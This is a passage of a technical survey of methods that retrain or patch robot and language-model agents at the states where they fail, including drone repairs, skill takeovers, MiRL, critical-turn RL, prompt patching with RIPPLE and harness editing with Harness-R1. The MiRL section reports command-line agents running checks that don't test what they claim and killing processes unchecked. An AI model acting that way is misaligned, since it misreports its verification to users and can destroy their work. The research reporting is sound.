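0.8 × average of [−log π(c|o)] over repairs + 0.2 × average of [−log π(a|o)] over the other states

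Here o is what the drone observes, c is the verified repair, and a is the action the current policy prefers. From the second round on, 30% of the repairs in each batch come from the previous round, so the drone doesn't forget them.

Each round copies the latest policy rather than the original, which preserves earlier improvements. But the retention term only discourages changes, whereas Lu and colleagues rejected any update that broke a protected start.

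To test the retention term, the researchers trained another policy for one round on repairs alone:

| Training | Success | Collisions | Share of actions that turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs and retained behaviour | 57.6% | 29.5% | 15.8% |
| Repairs alone | 57.5% | 32.0% | 19.6% |

Retention reduced collisions by 2.5 percentage points, but other failures, such as getting stuck, rose by about as much, so the success rate barely changed. The change is still useful because a crash is usually worse than a drone getting stuck. Replaying old repairs had no clear effect. The success rate after two rounds was 66.0% with replay and 65.7% without it.

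### Should training penalise the original action?

Wu and colleagues don't penalise the action that led to the failure. They argue that it is often only slightly worse than the repair and may be right in many other states. Their later flights suggest that a penalty would also have discouraged actions that were becoming safer. When the original policy repeated its failed action at the repaired points, it passed their test 27% of the time. Policies from later rounds passed with the same action 57% to 67% of the time, because they handled the rest of the flight better.

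The direct test is less conclusive. The researchers tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a network to make a preferred action more likely relative to a rejected one. Adding DPO to training on repairs alone changed the success rate from 57.5% to 58.0%, which is within the noise. Training with DPO alone reduced success to 0.1%. DPO rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the two actions, and that gap can grow even while both actions become less likely. The experiment shows that penalising the rejected action can't replace imitation here, but it doesn't show that adding the penalty to imitation does harm.

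Xu, Wang and Wan (2026) had used DPO on the same initial policy in *AeroDPO*. They rewound one or two actions from a collision and used an obstacle-avoidance rule to supply the preferred action. To protect take-off and landing, they excluded the first five steps and anything within 15 metres of the target. They changed only the part of the action that needed correcting, such as the height or heading. When they let the rule change every part at once, collisions in unfamiliar environments fell from 35.9% to 28.5%, but other failures rose from 10.3% to 23.1%, which they attributed to excessive hovering.

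In Wu and colleagues' tests, AeroDPO succeeded on 56.9% of routes, compared with 67.5% for AeroRSI after three rounds. The penalty may not be the reason for this gap, because AeroDPO also corrects only collisions and never checks whether the policy can continue flying from its corrections.

### Three rounds of repair

| Round | Success, all routes | Success, unfamiliar environments | Collisions | Timeouts | Median peak height |
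|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 36.9% | 38.6% | 1.2% | 10 m |
| 1 | 57.6% | 43.4% | 29.5% | 2.8% | 16 m |
| 2 | 66.0% | 45.8% | 21.3% | 5.0% | 29 m |
| 3 | 67.5% | 46.2% | 19.1% | 6.8% | 36 m |

The last gain is small enough to be due to chance. Repeating the search helped before that because the retrained policies failed in different places. On training routes where both the original policy and its first successor failed, the two failures were typically 40 metres apart, compared with 13 metres when one policy flew the same route twice. Training once on twice as many repairs from the original policy, with as many updates as two rounds, gave a success rate of 63.0%, compared with 66.0% for two rounds.

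Many repairs climb over obstacles, and the drone learned to fly higher in general, a side effect that success rates don't measure. This could be a problem where drones must stay low. When the researchers capped the height at 15 metres above the start, the final policy kept 13.2 points of its 16.2-point gain on the routes they tested.

Wu and colleagues compared the policies route by route but didn't report how many routes newly failed after each patch. Their test statistics imply that between the original and final policies, about 900 of the 3,005 test routes changed from failure to success and about 270 from success to failure. When one policy flies all the routes twice, about a quarter of the results change, or roughly 375 in each direction. Chance could therefore explain all 270 new failures, though the patches may have caused some of them. Flying each route several times with each policy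 would help distinguish failures caused by the patches from those due to chance.

### How long should a repair last?

AeroRSI changes one action and lets the policy continue, which may not be enough for a robot that has dropped an object and never learned to pick it up again. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, 2026) uses a separate AI agent to demonstrate a longer recovery. The unchanged policy then takes over as a test. If it fails to make progress, the simulator returns to the end of the demonstration and the agent continues from there.

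Here too the policy learns by imitation. In a preliminary simulation, it succeeded in 88 of 100 scenes after training on these recoveries, compared with 78 after the same number of extra updates on the original demonstrations, a difference of about two standard errors. Unlike the StateMask experiments, this comparison accounts for the effect of longer training.

### A practised skill takes over

*Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (Rui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repairs episodes on real robots, where an earlier state can't be restored, so a correction has to start while the failure can still be repaired. Short skills, such as picking up an object or closing a drawer, are trained from separate human demonstrations. A skill can take over when the policy for the whole task starts to fail, much as the recovery policy does in SafeExplorer.

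A learned detector takes as input the current camera images and the policy's next 16 planned actions. It is trained to output +0.5 during successful behaviour and −0.5 starting 16 actions before a recorded failure. If the output falls below zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model that can interpret images, identifies the stage of the task and selects the matching skill. The skill continues from where the policy stopped. Once Gemini classifies the stage as repaired, the policy resumes. If the repair fails, the same skill runs again, up to three times per episode.

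An episode completed with this help also contains the mistakes that made the help necessary. Rui and colleagues therefore keep only the accepted repair segments, from when the skill takes over until it hands back control. They discard everything else, including failed repairs and any episode that Gemini doesn't judge complete. They then train the policy to imitate the repair segments together with the original demonstrations, and collect new episodes with the updated policy. Like AeroRSI, this method is repeated imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

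For the tests, the researchers switched off the detector, Gemini and the skills. The effect was clearest in the task of opening a drawer, putting a roll of tape inside and closing it. The original policy succeeded in none of 20 attempts, and after one update it succeeded in seven. Its best result in the last three of four rounds was 12. The table gives the best of the last three evaluations for each task. For coffee and sweeping, it shows the average share of the task completed before the first failure.

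| Task | Reinforcement learning | Skills in sequence | Extra human demonstrations | Training on skill repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking three cubes | 53% | 77% | 80% | 83% |
| Drawer | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Making coffee | 16% | 39% | 46% | 71% |
| Sweeping blocks | 20% | 55% | 63% | 84% |

The extra demonstrations had the same total length as the repairs, so the large differences in coffee and sweeping suggest that corrections are more useful when they start where the policy has trouble. In the other two tasks, the advantage is one or two successes. Taking the best of three evaluations also inflates the figures. With 20 attempts per evaluation, a policy that truly succeeds half the time would score nearly 60% on average. This raises the figures for every learning method but not for the sequence of skills, which the researchers evaluated only once.

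The detector was right 71% to 83% of the time, and skills repaired 70% to 77% of the failures it correctly detected. Rui and colleagues calculate that three attempts should succeed at least 97% of the time, but this assumes the attempts are independent, and a skill that fails from an awkward position may well fail again from a similar one.

The skills need human teaching, but developers can reuse some of it. A robot trained on ten new demonstrations of picking up a sponge succeeded 5% of the time. Starting from a skill already trained to pick up cubes raised its success rate to 70%.

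### Stalling as a sign of a critical state

A robot that hardly moves can also be a sign of a difficult state. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) call this idling and detect it when the change in the robot's joint positions stays below a threshold for a set number of steps. People often pause before a delicate movement, and a policy trained on their demonstrations can learn to pause and never continue.

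In nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, 84.9% of failed episodes contained idling. Removing small movements from the training data and having the robot check its cameras less often could almost eliminate idling. But this often made the robot worse at the tasks, probably because it lost the precise movements that difficult moments require.

Instead, they override the action when the robot idles:

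new target position = 0.6 × current joint positions + 0.4 × starting joint positions

The intervention moves the robot back towards its starting pose and the policy tries again, so nobody needs to know the correct action. The average success rate rose by 4.4 percentage points. This gain is small given how many failures contained idling, so the stall was probably often a symptom of a problem that a small movement couldn't fix.

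On a real robot hand that had to plug in a connector, moving the arm up by five centimetres raised success by 15 to 35 percentage points, or three to seven more successes in 20 trials. The robot's policy had learned by imitating another policy trained with reinforcement learning in simulation. Its training data contained no pauses, so it idled for other reasons, such as differences between the simulator and the real robot.

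Chen and colleagues also used the resulting episodes for further imitation training in simulation. They trained the policy to make actions from successful episodes more likely and actions that led to idling in failed episodes less likely, with a penalty for departing from the original policy. This gave a success rate three percentage points higher than imitating the successes alone. Training against bad actions helped here, unlike in AeroRSI, but it had only a ninth of the weight given to imitating good ones.

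*CoachSI* (2026) confirms that robots rarely recover from a stall on their own. In 97% of continuations from stalled states, the robot made no further progress within 320 steps. Replacing the overall instruction with the correct next step made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete its next subgoal, an increase of 10.5 percentage points. These figures imply a rise from about 3% to 13%, so the robot still stalled in most cases.

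A pause doesn't always mean the policy has made a bad decision. In *STEP* (2026), some real robots stalled because their movements were too small to overcome friction. Zhang treats a pause as a stall only after a sustained lack of useful progress. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) uses a learned measure of task progress, which detected 95% of stalls with a false-alarm rate of 7%. Checking for idling also misses failures in which the robot keeps moving, such as a drone flying into a tree.

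### Checking what the robot could already do

| | AeroRSI | Skill-space shooting | Perturbing an idle robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it finds the state | Goes back 1 to 16 actions from a failure | Predicts failure from images and planned actions | Detects that the robot has almost stopped |
| Source of the correction | The policy's own samples and simple rules | Skills taught by people and chosen by Gemini | A fixed movement, then the policy itself |
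| Test of unaffected behaviour | Whole routes, collisions, turning and height | Whole tasks only | Whole tasks only |
| Setting | Simulation | Real robots | Simulation and a real robot hand |

None of the three papers reports how often the patched robot fails in episodes that it would have completed without the patch. *WayFinder* (2026) comes closer. Its simulated robot queries a language model for a new route when it appears to stall, and the paper counts rescued episodes separately from those in which the new route diverted the robot from a workable path or caused a new failure. In a coastal environment, the largest model had a recovery rate of 52% and a failed recovery rate of 8%. Some of the harm came from false alarms while the robot was going around large obstacles.

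A patch for one task can make a robot worse at another, so robots that learn several tasks need a further check. *F4R* (2026) found that one round of training on failures raised success at putting fruit in a basket from 65% to 100%, but success at putting a cup on a coaster fell from 60% to 50%. After a second round that included the new failures, the rates were 95% and 90%. The figures are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials each, so the cup task's initial drop may have been only two more failed episodes.

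*Dream to Remember* (2026) measures this kind of damage as retention, the change in success rate compared with the original policy. One fine-tuning method lowered success rates by 36 to 53 percentage points across five tasks. Rehearsing earlier material reduced the losses to 10 to 22 points.

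## Language-model agents retrained where their errors occur

Restoring a robot to an earlier state usually takes a simulator, but most of a language-model agent's state is text. Before each step, the agent reads the user's instruction, its earlier steps and their outputs, which researchers together call the prefix. An action is the agent's next step, typically brief reasoning followed by a call to a tool, such as a command for a computer's command line.

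The prefix can omit part of the state, because the agent's commands also change files that it may never have looked at. The prefix also records the agent's mistakes, which can influence what the agent does next. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small agents that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Telling them not to repeat the call did not reduce the repetition.

### Finding errors that recur

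Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MiRL*, retrained an agent that works on a command line. Each task has an instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment) and tests that check the container's final state. The agent takes dozens of steps per task, and often only one or two wrong steps cause a failure.

Many of these errors depend on a detail of one task, such as the format of a particular log file, so correcting them is unlikely to help elsewhere. The researchers therefore looked for errors that recur across tasks, which they call misbehaviours. They searched for them as follows:

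1. The agent, a small model called Qwen3.5-4B, proposes its next step.
2. A larger model, the error localiser, reads the prefix and the proposed step. It doesn't know how the run will end, and flags the step only if it is likely to lead to failure.
3. If the localiser flags the step, a teacher model writes a replacement, which the localiser checks in the same way. After three unsuccessful tries, the researchers discard the run.
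4. The container executes the accepted step, and the run continues.

The corrections keep an early error from hiding later ones. The agent never learns to imitate the corrections, but they remain in the prefix, so some later errors occur in states the agent would rarely reach alone. Practicing in those states may still be useful, because the agent could start reaching them once it stops making the earlier error.

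Two runs in each of 2,017 environments produced 12,746 flagged steps, or about three per run. Another model sorted them into types. Eight misbehaviours accounted for 52.1% of the flagged steps, and at least one of the eight occurred in 75.4% of the environments. The most common was running a check that doesn't test what the agent claims. In one case, the agent wanted to see what a program recommends at a score of 1, but entered values that give a score of 7, which it had already tried. Others included retrying a failed command without fixing the cause and killing processes without checking what they were.

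The localiser's judgement is a weaker test than AeroRSI's, which continued the flight from both the original action and the repair. Here, the same model acts as localiser and teacher, and nobody compares how the run would end with the original step and with its replacement. The second most common misbehaviour, at 11.5% of flagged steps, is repeating a check whose answer is already in the prefix. This wastes time but seldom causes a failure, so the localiser probably flags some harmless steps.

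### Restarting just before the error

To build the training set, Tian and colleagues selected 80 prefixes for each misbehaviour, each ending just before the error. They had not saved the containers, so they reran each prefix's commands in a fresh container and kept the prefix only if every output matched the recording exactly. This left 219 of the 640 prefixes, from 189 environments, and removed tasks whose outputs vary with time, chance or the network.

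The agent attempts the rest of the task 16 times from the same prefix, and training makes the steps in attempts with above-average rewards more likely. An attempt earns a reward of 1 only if it passes the tests and avoids the misbehaviour. Another model reads the first five steps after the prefix to judge whether the misbehaviour occurred. If passing the tests were enough, an agent that submitted unchecked work would still earn the reward whenever the work happened to be right.

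The agent trains only from these prefixes, with no penalty for departing from the original policy. In some of the *RICE* experiments, training only from critical states made the agent worse at whole episodes. Here, scores on whole tasks rose, perhaps because the prefixes came from many environments and the agent practised each task to the end.

The table shows results on two benchmarks of command-line tasks, neither of which overlaps the training environments. TMax-4B is a published agent trained from the same original model on tasks drawn from a pool of 14,600 environments. Its training used almost three times as many practice runs as MiRL.

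| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary starts, 189 random environments | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| Ordinary starts, the environments with misbehaviours | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| Starts just before a misbehaviour | 45.3% | 18.0% |
| The same, plus the condition of avoiding it (MiRL) | 51.8% | 21.3% |
| TMax-4B | 47.4% | 20.6% |

The original model scored 32.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite. Practising from ordinary starts in the environments with misbehaviours worked worst, probably because those tasks are harder. In 42.9% of the groups of 16 attempts, every attempt failed, which left nothing to learn from. Starting just before a misbehaviour raised the score by 7.9 points. The experiment doesn't include starts from random points in the same tasks, so some of this gain may come from having less of the task left.

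The researchers used Terminal-Bench Lite scores to choose which version of each agent to keep, which inflates those scores, so Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the fairer test. In 16 further evaluations on it, MiRL averaged 21.1% and TMax-4B 20.2%, a difference of about one standard error. The researchers trained each agent only once, so these comparisons don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

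There is clearer evidence that MiRL reduced the misbehaviours themselves. An agent that samples its steps can act well or badly in the same state, so a patch changes how likely an error is. The researchers took 20 new prefixes for each of four misbehaviours and had each agent continue 16 times from every prefix. From the prefixes where the original agent had run a misleading check, it did so again in 26.7% of its new attempts, compared with 8.1% after MiRL. The drop was similar, from 29.8% to 11.7%, when measured with a second judge that was not used in training.

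TMax-4B still ran misleading checks in 22.5% of attempts. It also printed binary files as text in 21.9% of attempts from the relevant prefixes, compared with 4.1% for the original model. Training that rewards only the final result can therefore make an error more common.

Over 16 attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, MiRL solved 39.3% of tasks at least once, well above the original model's rate. TMax-4B solved fewer tasks than the original model, so its training had probably made it less likely to solve some tasks that the original could solve. These tests cover tasks that MiRL did not target, but they are all command-line tasks, so they don't show whether the agent got worse at other kinds of work.

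Other methods also learn from failed runs. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) restarts a run from the turn where it went wrong, while *SENTINEL* (2026) turns recurring errors into new training tasks.

### Choosing which turn to train

The turn where a failure appears isn't always the best one to train. In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this with two kinds of task from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. In missing-function tasks, the user asks for something that requires an unavailable tool. The agent should wait, then call the tool when a message in the next turn announces it. In missing-argument tasks, the tool is available, but the user supplies a necessary detail only in the next turn. In both, the first turn is the decision turn and the second is the recovery turn.

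A mixture of successes and failures across runs doesn't show which turn caused the difference. In one group of missing-function runs, the agent correctly declined to act in every decision turn, yet some runs succeeded and others failed. The difference arose in later turns, so training on the decision turn would have rewarded or penalised the same correct behaviour by chance.

The researchers group similar situations into a phase, such as "a needed tool is unavailable". A phase is a critical state if there is a score z, available within a few turns, that meets three conditions:

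- Once the situation and z are known, the action gives no further information about the final result.
- Some action has a higher expected z than the average under a reference policy, by at least a chosen margin.
- The expected z differs between the actions that the agent actually tries.

This criterion is narrower than the first section's definition of a critical state. The fork in that section would not qualify if the agent always went left, because the agent would never try the better action. That restriction makes sense for a method that learns only from the agent's own attempts. If the agent went right on one visit in ten, the variance in expected success would be 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.3)², or 0.0225.

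To measure this variance, the researchers sampled eight actions in the same situation and continued four times from each. The total variance of z splits into two parts:

Var(z) = variance between the actions' expected scores + average variance after the same action

Training can exploit the first part, while the second is noise from later events. Averaging four continuations leaves some noise in each action's score, so the researchers subtract an estimate of that noise from the variance. They then train the agent on the turn with the largest corrected variance, provided that turn meets the other conditions.

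The table shows the results of training each turn separately with a version of Google's Gemma 4 model and testing on 200 tasks of each kind.

| Task and trained turn | Variance between actions | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing function, recovery (selected) | 0.0267 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Missing function, decision | 0.0103 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Missing argument, decision (selected) | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
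| Missing argument, recovery | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

The measure identified the better turn in both kinds of task. The 14-point gain is convincing, but the two missing-argument results differ by only about six tasks out of 200. The results for the selected turns are averages of four training runs, while the others come from one run each.

The missing-function patch also worked when the tool was announced with a vaguer message that the agent had not seen in training, "I adjusted things on my end". Success rose from 9.5% to 22.5%. By contrast, training the agent to imitate fixed correct calls at the recovery turn left it six points below the original. It had started to call the tool even when it should have declined.

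The best turn to train also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues trained NVIDIA's Nemotron at the decision turn in missing-function tasks, which raised its success rate from 40.8% to 45.2%. In a separate application, they trained Nemotron to stop repeating tool calls that had already returned a usable result. Its choices between calling a tool and answering then matched a stronger model's about 75% of the time, up from 37%. Such a patch could also suppress necessary calls, so they checked 20 cases where a call was needed. The original model skipped the call in two cases, and the patched versions skipped it in two or three.

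### How much the other turns may change

Training on one turn also affects the others through the shared weights. To limit the possible harm, Chen and colleagues compare the updated agent with a hypothetical hybrid that uses the updated policy at the selected turn and the old policy everywhere else. The hybrid's improvement over the old agent is the surrogate gain p. The updated agent's true gain is at least

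G = p − κδ, with κ = √2 × R_max

R_max is the largest possible absolute value of the return. The drift δ is the square root of D. D is the total change in the policy over all the other turns of an episode, averaged over the updated agent's episodes. The change at each turn is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The bound follows from comparing the updated agent's episodes with the hybrid's. The two policies' expected returns can differ by at most 2R_max times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two policies. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to √(D/2), so the returns differ by at most R_max × √(2D), which is κδ.

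If the surrogate gain is 0.14 and the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then R_max is 1 and κ is about 1.41. The bound is then positive only if δ is below 0.099, or D below 0.0098. If the agent chooses between two equally likely actions at one other turn, raising the probability of one from 50% to 57% reaches the limit on D. With 20 such turns, raising it to 51.6% at each has the same effect.

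Subtracting 0.5 from every return makes the calculation less strict, because it reduces R_max to 0.5 without changing any gains. This doubles the limit on δ, so the 20 shifts can reach about 53%, which is still very little. The allowed D is proportional to the square of the gain, so a surrogate gain of 0.038 allows a D about 14 times smaller than a gain of 0.14 does.

The bound is this strict because it assumes that changes elsewhere do as much harm as possible, but some may be harmless or helpful. The researchers did not estimate D for their trained agents, so the bound doesn't guarantee any of their reported gains. If a patch is applied only at the selected turn and doesn't change the weights, δ is zero and the true gain equals the surrogate gain.

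Side effects did appear in a longer Gemma training run. Between training steps 30 and 45, success fell from 72% to 68% in ordinary multi-turn tasks and from 61% to 53% in tasks with long contexts, neither of which the patch targeted. The agent was still improving on its practice tasks then, so a developer watching only those tasks would have missed the losses.

### Supplying missing practice before reinforcement learning

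Restarting at an error helps only if the agent sometimes finds a way to succeed from there. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, instead changed the network before reinforcement learning. They studied models that solve problems by writing out their reasoning, without tools. The state is the reasoning so far, and each action adds the next piece of text.

Some short phrases in a model's attempt at a problem predict a wrong answer. When a small model, OLMo2-1B, solved school mathematics problems, only 5.6% of attempts containing "Let's recheck" succeeded. Such phrases mark states from which the model rarely recovers, though they don't necessarily cause the failures. Over 210 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's overall success rate rose from nearly zero to 47%, while the share of attempts that entered these states stayed between 5% and 7%. Yet for 46% of the affected questions,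 at least one of the model's other attempts was correct.

The researchers searched the pretraining data for passages containing such phrases and collected 35 million tokens (words or parts of words). They continued pretraining the model on this text and then repeated the same reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a control model on the same amount of text containing neutral phrases such as "step 1".

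The method worked best when the researchers added the text before mid-training, a later stage of pretraining with more material on reasoning. Test accuracy then averaged 38.2% over three reinforcement learning runs, compared with 37.4% without the extra text and 36.2% for the control. Accuracy varied by about one point between runs, so the 0.8-point gain could easily be due to chance.

### Entry rate and recovery rate

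The success rate from the failure states rose in all three runs, by 3.5, 5.5 and 3.3 points. In two of them, the model also entered those states more often. The table compares each run with and without the targeted text.

| Run | Entry rate | Recovery rate | Success in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% → 10.6% | 25.7% → 29.2% | 42.4% → 43.7% | 36.2% → 39.2% |
| 2 | 4.7% → 5.4% | 23.0% → 28.5% | 40.8% → 44.5% | 38.2% → 38.9% |
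| 3 | 10.1% → 6.9% | 24.1% → 27.4% | 43.6% → 42.2% | 37.9% → 36.5% |

If e is the entry rate, r the recovery rate and q the success rate of all other attempts, then

overall success = e × r + (1 − e) × q

In the first run, recovery improved, but the number of failed attempts that passed through a failure state rose from 4.2 to 7.5 in every hundred. Overall success in training rose because q increased from 43.4% to 45.4%. If q had stayed the same, overall success would have fallen from 42.4% to 41.9%. In the third run, the model entered failure states less often and recovered more often, but overall success fell because q dropped from 45.8% to 43.3%.

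The recovery rate can rise even when no result has changed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts contain a failure phrase and 25 of those succeed, while 400 of the other 900 succeed. If the model then uses a failure phrase in 100 of those 900 attempts, 35 of which succeed as before, the recovery rate rises from 25% to 30%. The success rate of the remaining 800 attempts also rises, from 44.4% to 45.6%, although the total is still 425 successes.

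The control model may be an example of this. In the first run, its recovery rate rose from 25.7% to 28.7% and its entry rate from 5.7% to 6.7%, but its overall success in training stayed at 42.4%. As Wang and Chen acknowledge, the accuracy gain from their method therefore can't be attributed to the failure states alone.

The same caution applies to their most striking result. With a stronger model, Qwen3-4B, none of the 56 attempts containing "the inverse of A" succeeded before the extra pretraining. Afterwards, 49.9% of 2,219 such attempts did. The model may well have learned the operation, but it also used the phrase about 40 times as often, so many of these attempts may have been on easier questions.

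Results were weaker when the researchers added the text to released base models, which had already finished mid-training. OLMo2-1B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 59.3% to 60.6%, but the control reached 60.0%. Its accuracy on a mixture of mathematics, common sense and factual questions fell from 52.6% to 51.5%. The released models recovered from the targeted phrases less often in eight of 12 comparisons, although some of these involve few attempts. Qwen3-4B's recovery rate on the mixture fell from 57.9% to 43.7% and its entry rate rose from 1.5% to 7.7%, but its test accuracy rose from 72.9% to 74.0%.

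Training on too much targeted text can severely reduce a model's performance. Before any reinforcement learning, training on 35 million tokens raised Qwen3-4B's average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 37.5% to 40.5%, but training on a billion tokens lowered it to 18.8%.

Developers can compare recovery more fairly by starting both agents from the same states, because the result then can't depend on which states each agent gets into on its own. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) used 191 prefixes that contained a failed tool call. A model trained with reinforcement learning corrected the call in its next step 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original model. Developers also have to count errors in complete runs from ordinary starts to find out how often each agent gets into such states.

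## Language-model agents patched through instructions and software

Retraining an agent on the states where it makes errors changes weights that it also uses everywhere else. Developers can instead keep the weights fixed and change the agent's written instructions or the software that connects it to its tools. They can read such a patch before using it and remove it if it does harm.

An instruction can affect steps it wasn't written for, because the model reads it before every step. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) compared office-automation agents with and without added written procedures, known as skills, in nearly 6,000 runs. With the skills, the agents failed some tasks that they had solved without them. A skill in the prompt sometimes changed an agent's behaviour even when the agent never used it. In other cases, the skill overrode the agent's reading of its inputs or kept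 it from checking its outputs.

### Testing each patch on top of the others

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Ripples*, developed RIPPLE, a method that adds instructions one at a time and checks how they work together. Their agent edits workflows, files that define a service's steps, such as greeting a caller and transferring the call. It receives a damaged workflow and a request, and must return a version that the service accepts.

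The agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a finished language model whose weights stay fixed. Its actions depend on its prompt as well as its weights, so a new instruction does change its policy, but no part of RIPPLE trains that policy by reinforcement learning. Rewards only determine which instructions to keep:

1. The agent attempts each of 35 training tasks three times. RIPPLE selects the 15 tasks with the most variable rewards and examines the worst attempt at each.
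2. Fixed rules search the log for six kinds of failure, such as failed tool calls or changes that nobody requested.
3. Each diagnosis points to one of seven segments of the prompt and to a ready-made instruction for it. The researchers wrote all 23 instructions in advance.
4. RIPPLE adds each candidate to the starting prompt by itself and measures the change in average reward. It drops candidates that bring no gain and ranks the rest.
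5. In that order, it adds each candidate to the patches accepted so far and replays a second set of tasks. It keeps the candidate if the average reward falls by at most 0.05 and correctness by at most 0.10.

Correctness measures how closely the result matches a reference workflow. It has its own limit because the reward also counts acceptance by the service, unnecessary changes and cost, so the reward could rise while correctness falls. In 20 logged decisions, though, the reward limit alone would have given the same results.

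The last step is needed because a patch's value depends on the policy it modifies. In the performance difference identity, advantages are relative to the old policy, and once a patch is accepted, the patched policy becomes the old policy for the next patch.

### Two instructions that clash

One of the instructions requires the agent to look up the real identifier of every external resource before filling in a field. Another requires it to look up only newly introduced resources and keep existing identifiers that appear valid. When RIPPLE added each instruction alone, the average reward on the training tasks rose, and the second instruction raised it by 0.0465.

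If a damaged workflow contains a plausible identifier for a call queue that no longer exists, an agent given only the first instruction looks up the current identifier, but an agent given both may keep the old one, and the service then rejects the workflow. When RIPPLE added the second instruction to four accepted patches that included the first, success on the replayed tasks fell from 35.4% to zero, so RIPPLE rejected the second instruction.

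### With and without the replay check

Mao and colleagues tested several versions of RIPPLE on 39 new tasks, with three attempts at each. The versions with replay differ in which tasks they replay and how they average the results.

| Version | Patches | Success | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0 | 54.7% | 74.9% |
| Replay, all tasks weighted equally | 4 | 77.8% | 75.7% |
| Replay, fixed set of tasks | 4 | 76.1% | 77.9% |
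| Replay, workflow types weighted equally | 4 | 69.2% | 76.8% |
| The same, after a second round | 6 | 64.1% | 74.3% |
| No replay check | 6 | 71.8% | 75.6% |

The best version raised success by 23.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 13 to 34 points, but the tasks came from only four workflows. Two weaker models each gained 6.8 points with the same library of instructions.

The evidence for the replay check itself is much weaker. Without the check, the success rate on the new tasks was 71.8%, six points below the best version, a difference of seven attempts out of 117. One version with replay did worse, at 69.2%. It used four patches, and the version without the check used those four plus two that replay had rejected, including the clashing instruction. Adding the rejected patches therefore went with a slightly higher success rate.

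The version with a fixed set of replay tasks also contains both clashing instructions and succeeded 76.1% of the time. The clash may depend on the order of the instructions or on how many tasks contain outdated identifiers. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their example doesn't show how common such interactions are.

The check can also let harm build up, because it limits the loss from each patch but not the total. In the version that weights workflow types equally, the first patch raised the replay reward from 0.431 to 0.503. The next three lowered it to 0.496, 0.456 and 0.443, each by less than the permitted 0.05. On the new tasks, the first patch alone achieved 70.9% success and 82.2% correctness, so the other three added nothing to success and probably reduced correctness. A second round of patches made the results even worse. Similarly, the look-up table in *EDGE* lost most of its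 benefit when it grew too large. Mao and colleagues suggest also limiting the total loss since the start of a round.

*GRASP* (2026) groups an agent's failures by cause, proposes edits to the agent's written skills, and tests each edit on separate tasks before accepting it.

### Learning to edit the software around a model

Checks in the software that carries out a model's actions apply even when the model ignores its instructions. In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write patches for this software, called the harness. The agent they patched, Qwen3.5-9B with its weights fixed, shops in a simulated online store (WebShop), does household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld) and answers questions about databases or edits them (DBBench).

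A patch can contain code that runs at up to four points in an episode. At the start, it can add general guidance. Before each decision, it can add a hint that depends on the situation. Before an action takes effect, it can block the action and ask the agent to choose again or, in some environments, replace the action. After the environment responds, it can help the agent recover from a problem.

The model that writes the patches, called the engineer, is separate from the agent and also has nine billion parameters. It first learned by imitating 877 patches written by GPT-5.5 that had not lowered the agent's reward. Reinforcement learning followed. The engineer reads a batch of failed episodes and writes a patch, and the agent then repeats the whole batch, including the tasks it had already solved. The engineer's reward for a valid patch is

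average reward with the patch − average reward without it

A harmful patch therefore earns a negative reward. The engineer writes eight patches for each batch, and training makes the better ones more likely. Harness-R1 thus uses reinforcement learning to train the engineer, while the patched agent is a fixed language model.

The patches raised the agent's average success rate over the three benchmarks from 44.3% to 53.6%. The agent reached 46.4% with patches from an engineer that had only learned by imitation, and 48.8% with patches from the best of six larger models that Shao and colleagues prompted to write them.

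In these tests, the engineer worked from failures on the same tasks that the agent then repeated. Shao and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the engineer was given ten failures per benchmark and wrote one patch for all the other tasks. Its patches raised success on those 1,270 tasks by an average of 8.9 points over three repeats, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Patches by Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, lowered success by 4.3 points under the same conditions.

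### Removing one intervention point at a time

In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues kept the patches fixed and disabled the code at one point at a time. The full patch averaged a success rate of 53.1%, 8.9 points above the rate without intervention.

| Version | WebShop | ALFWorld | DBBench | Average | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full patch | 41.6% | 52.1% | 65.4% | 53.1% | |
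| Without code before an action | 31.5% | 50.7% | 65.4% | 49.2% | 3.9 |
| Without code after feedback | 41.7% | 41.9% | 65.8% | 49.8% | 3.3 |
| Without code at the episode's start | 41.5% | 51.3% | 63.8% | 52.2% | 0.9 |
| Without code before a decision | 41.5% | 50.4% | 65.6% | 52.5% | 0.6 |
| No intervention | 31.8% | 40.7% | 60.1% | 44.2% | 8.9 |

Shao and colleagues warn against adding up the four losses, which total 8.7 points, as if they were shares of the total gain, because one patch can coordinate several intervention points and the WebShop patches contain only code that runs before an action.

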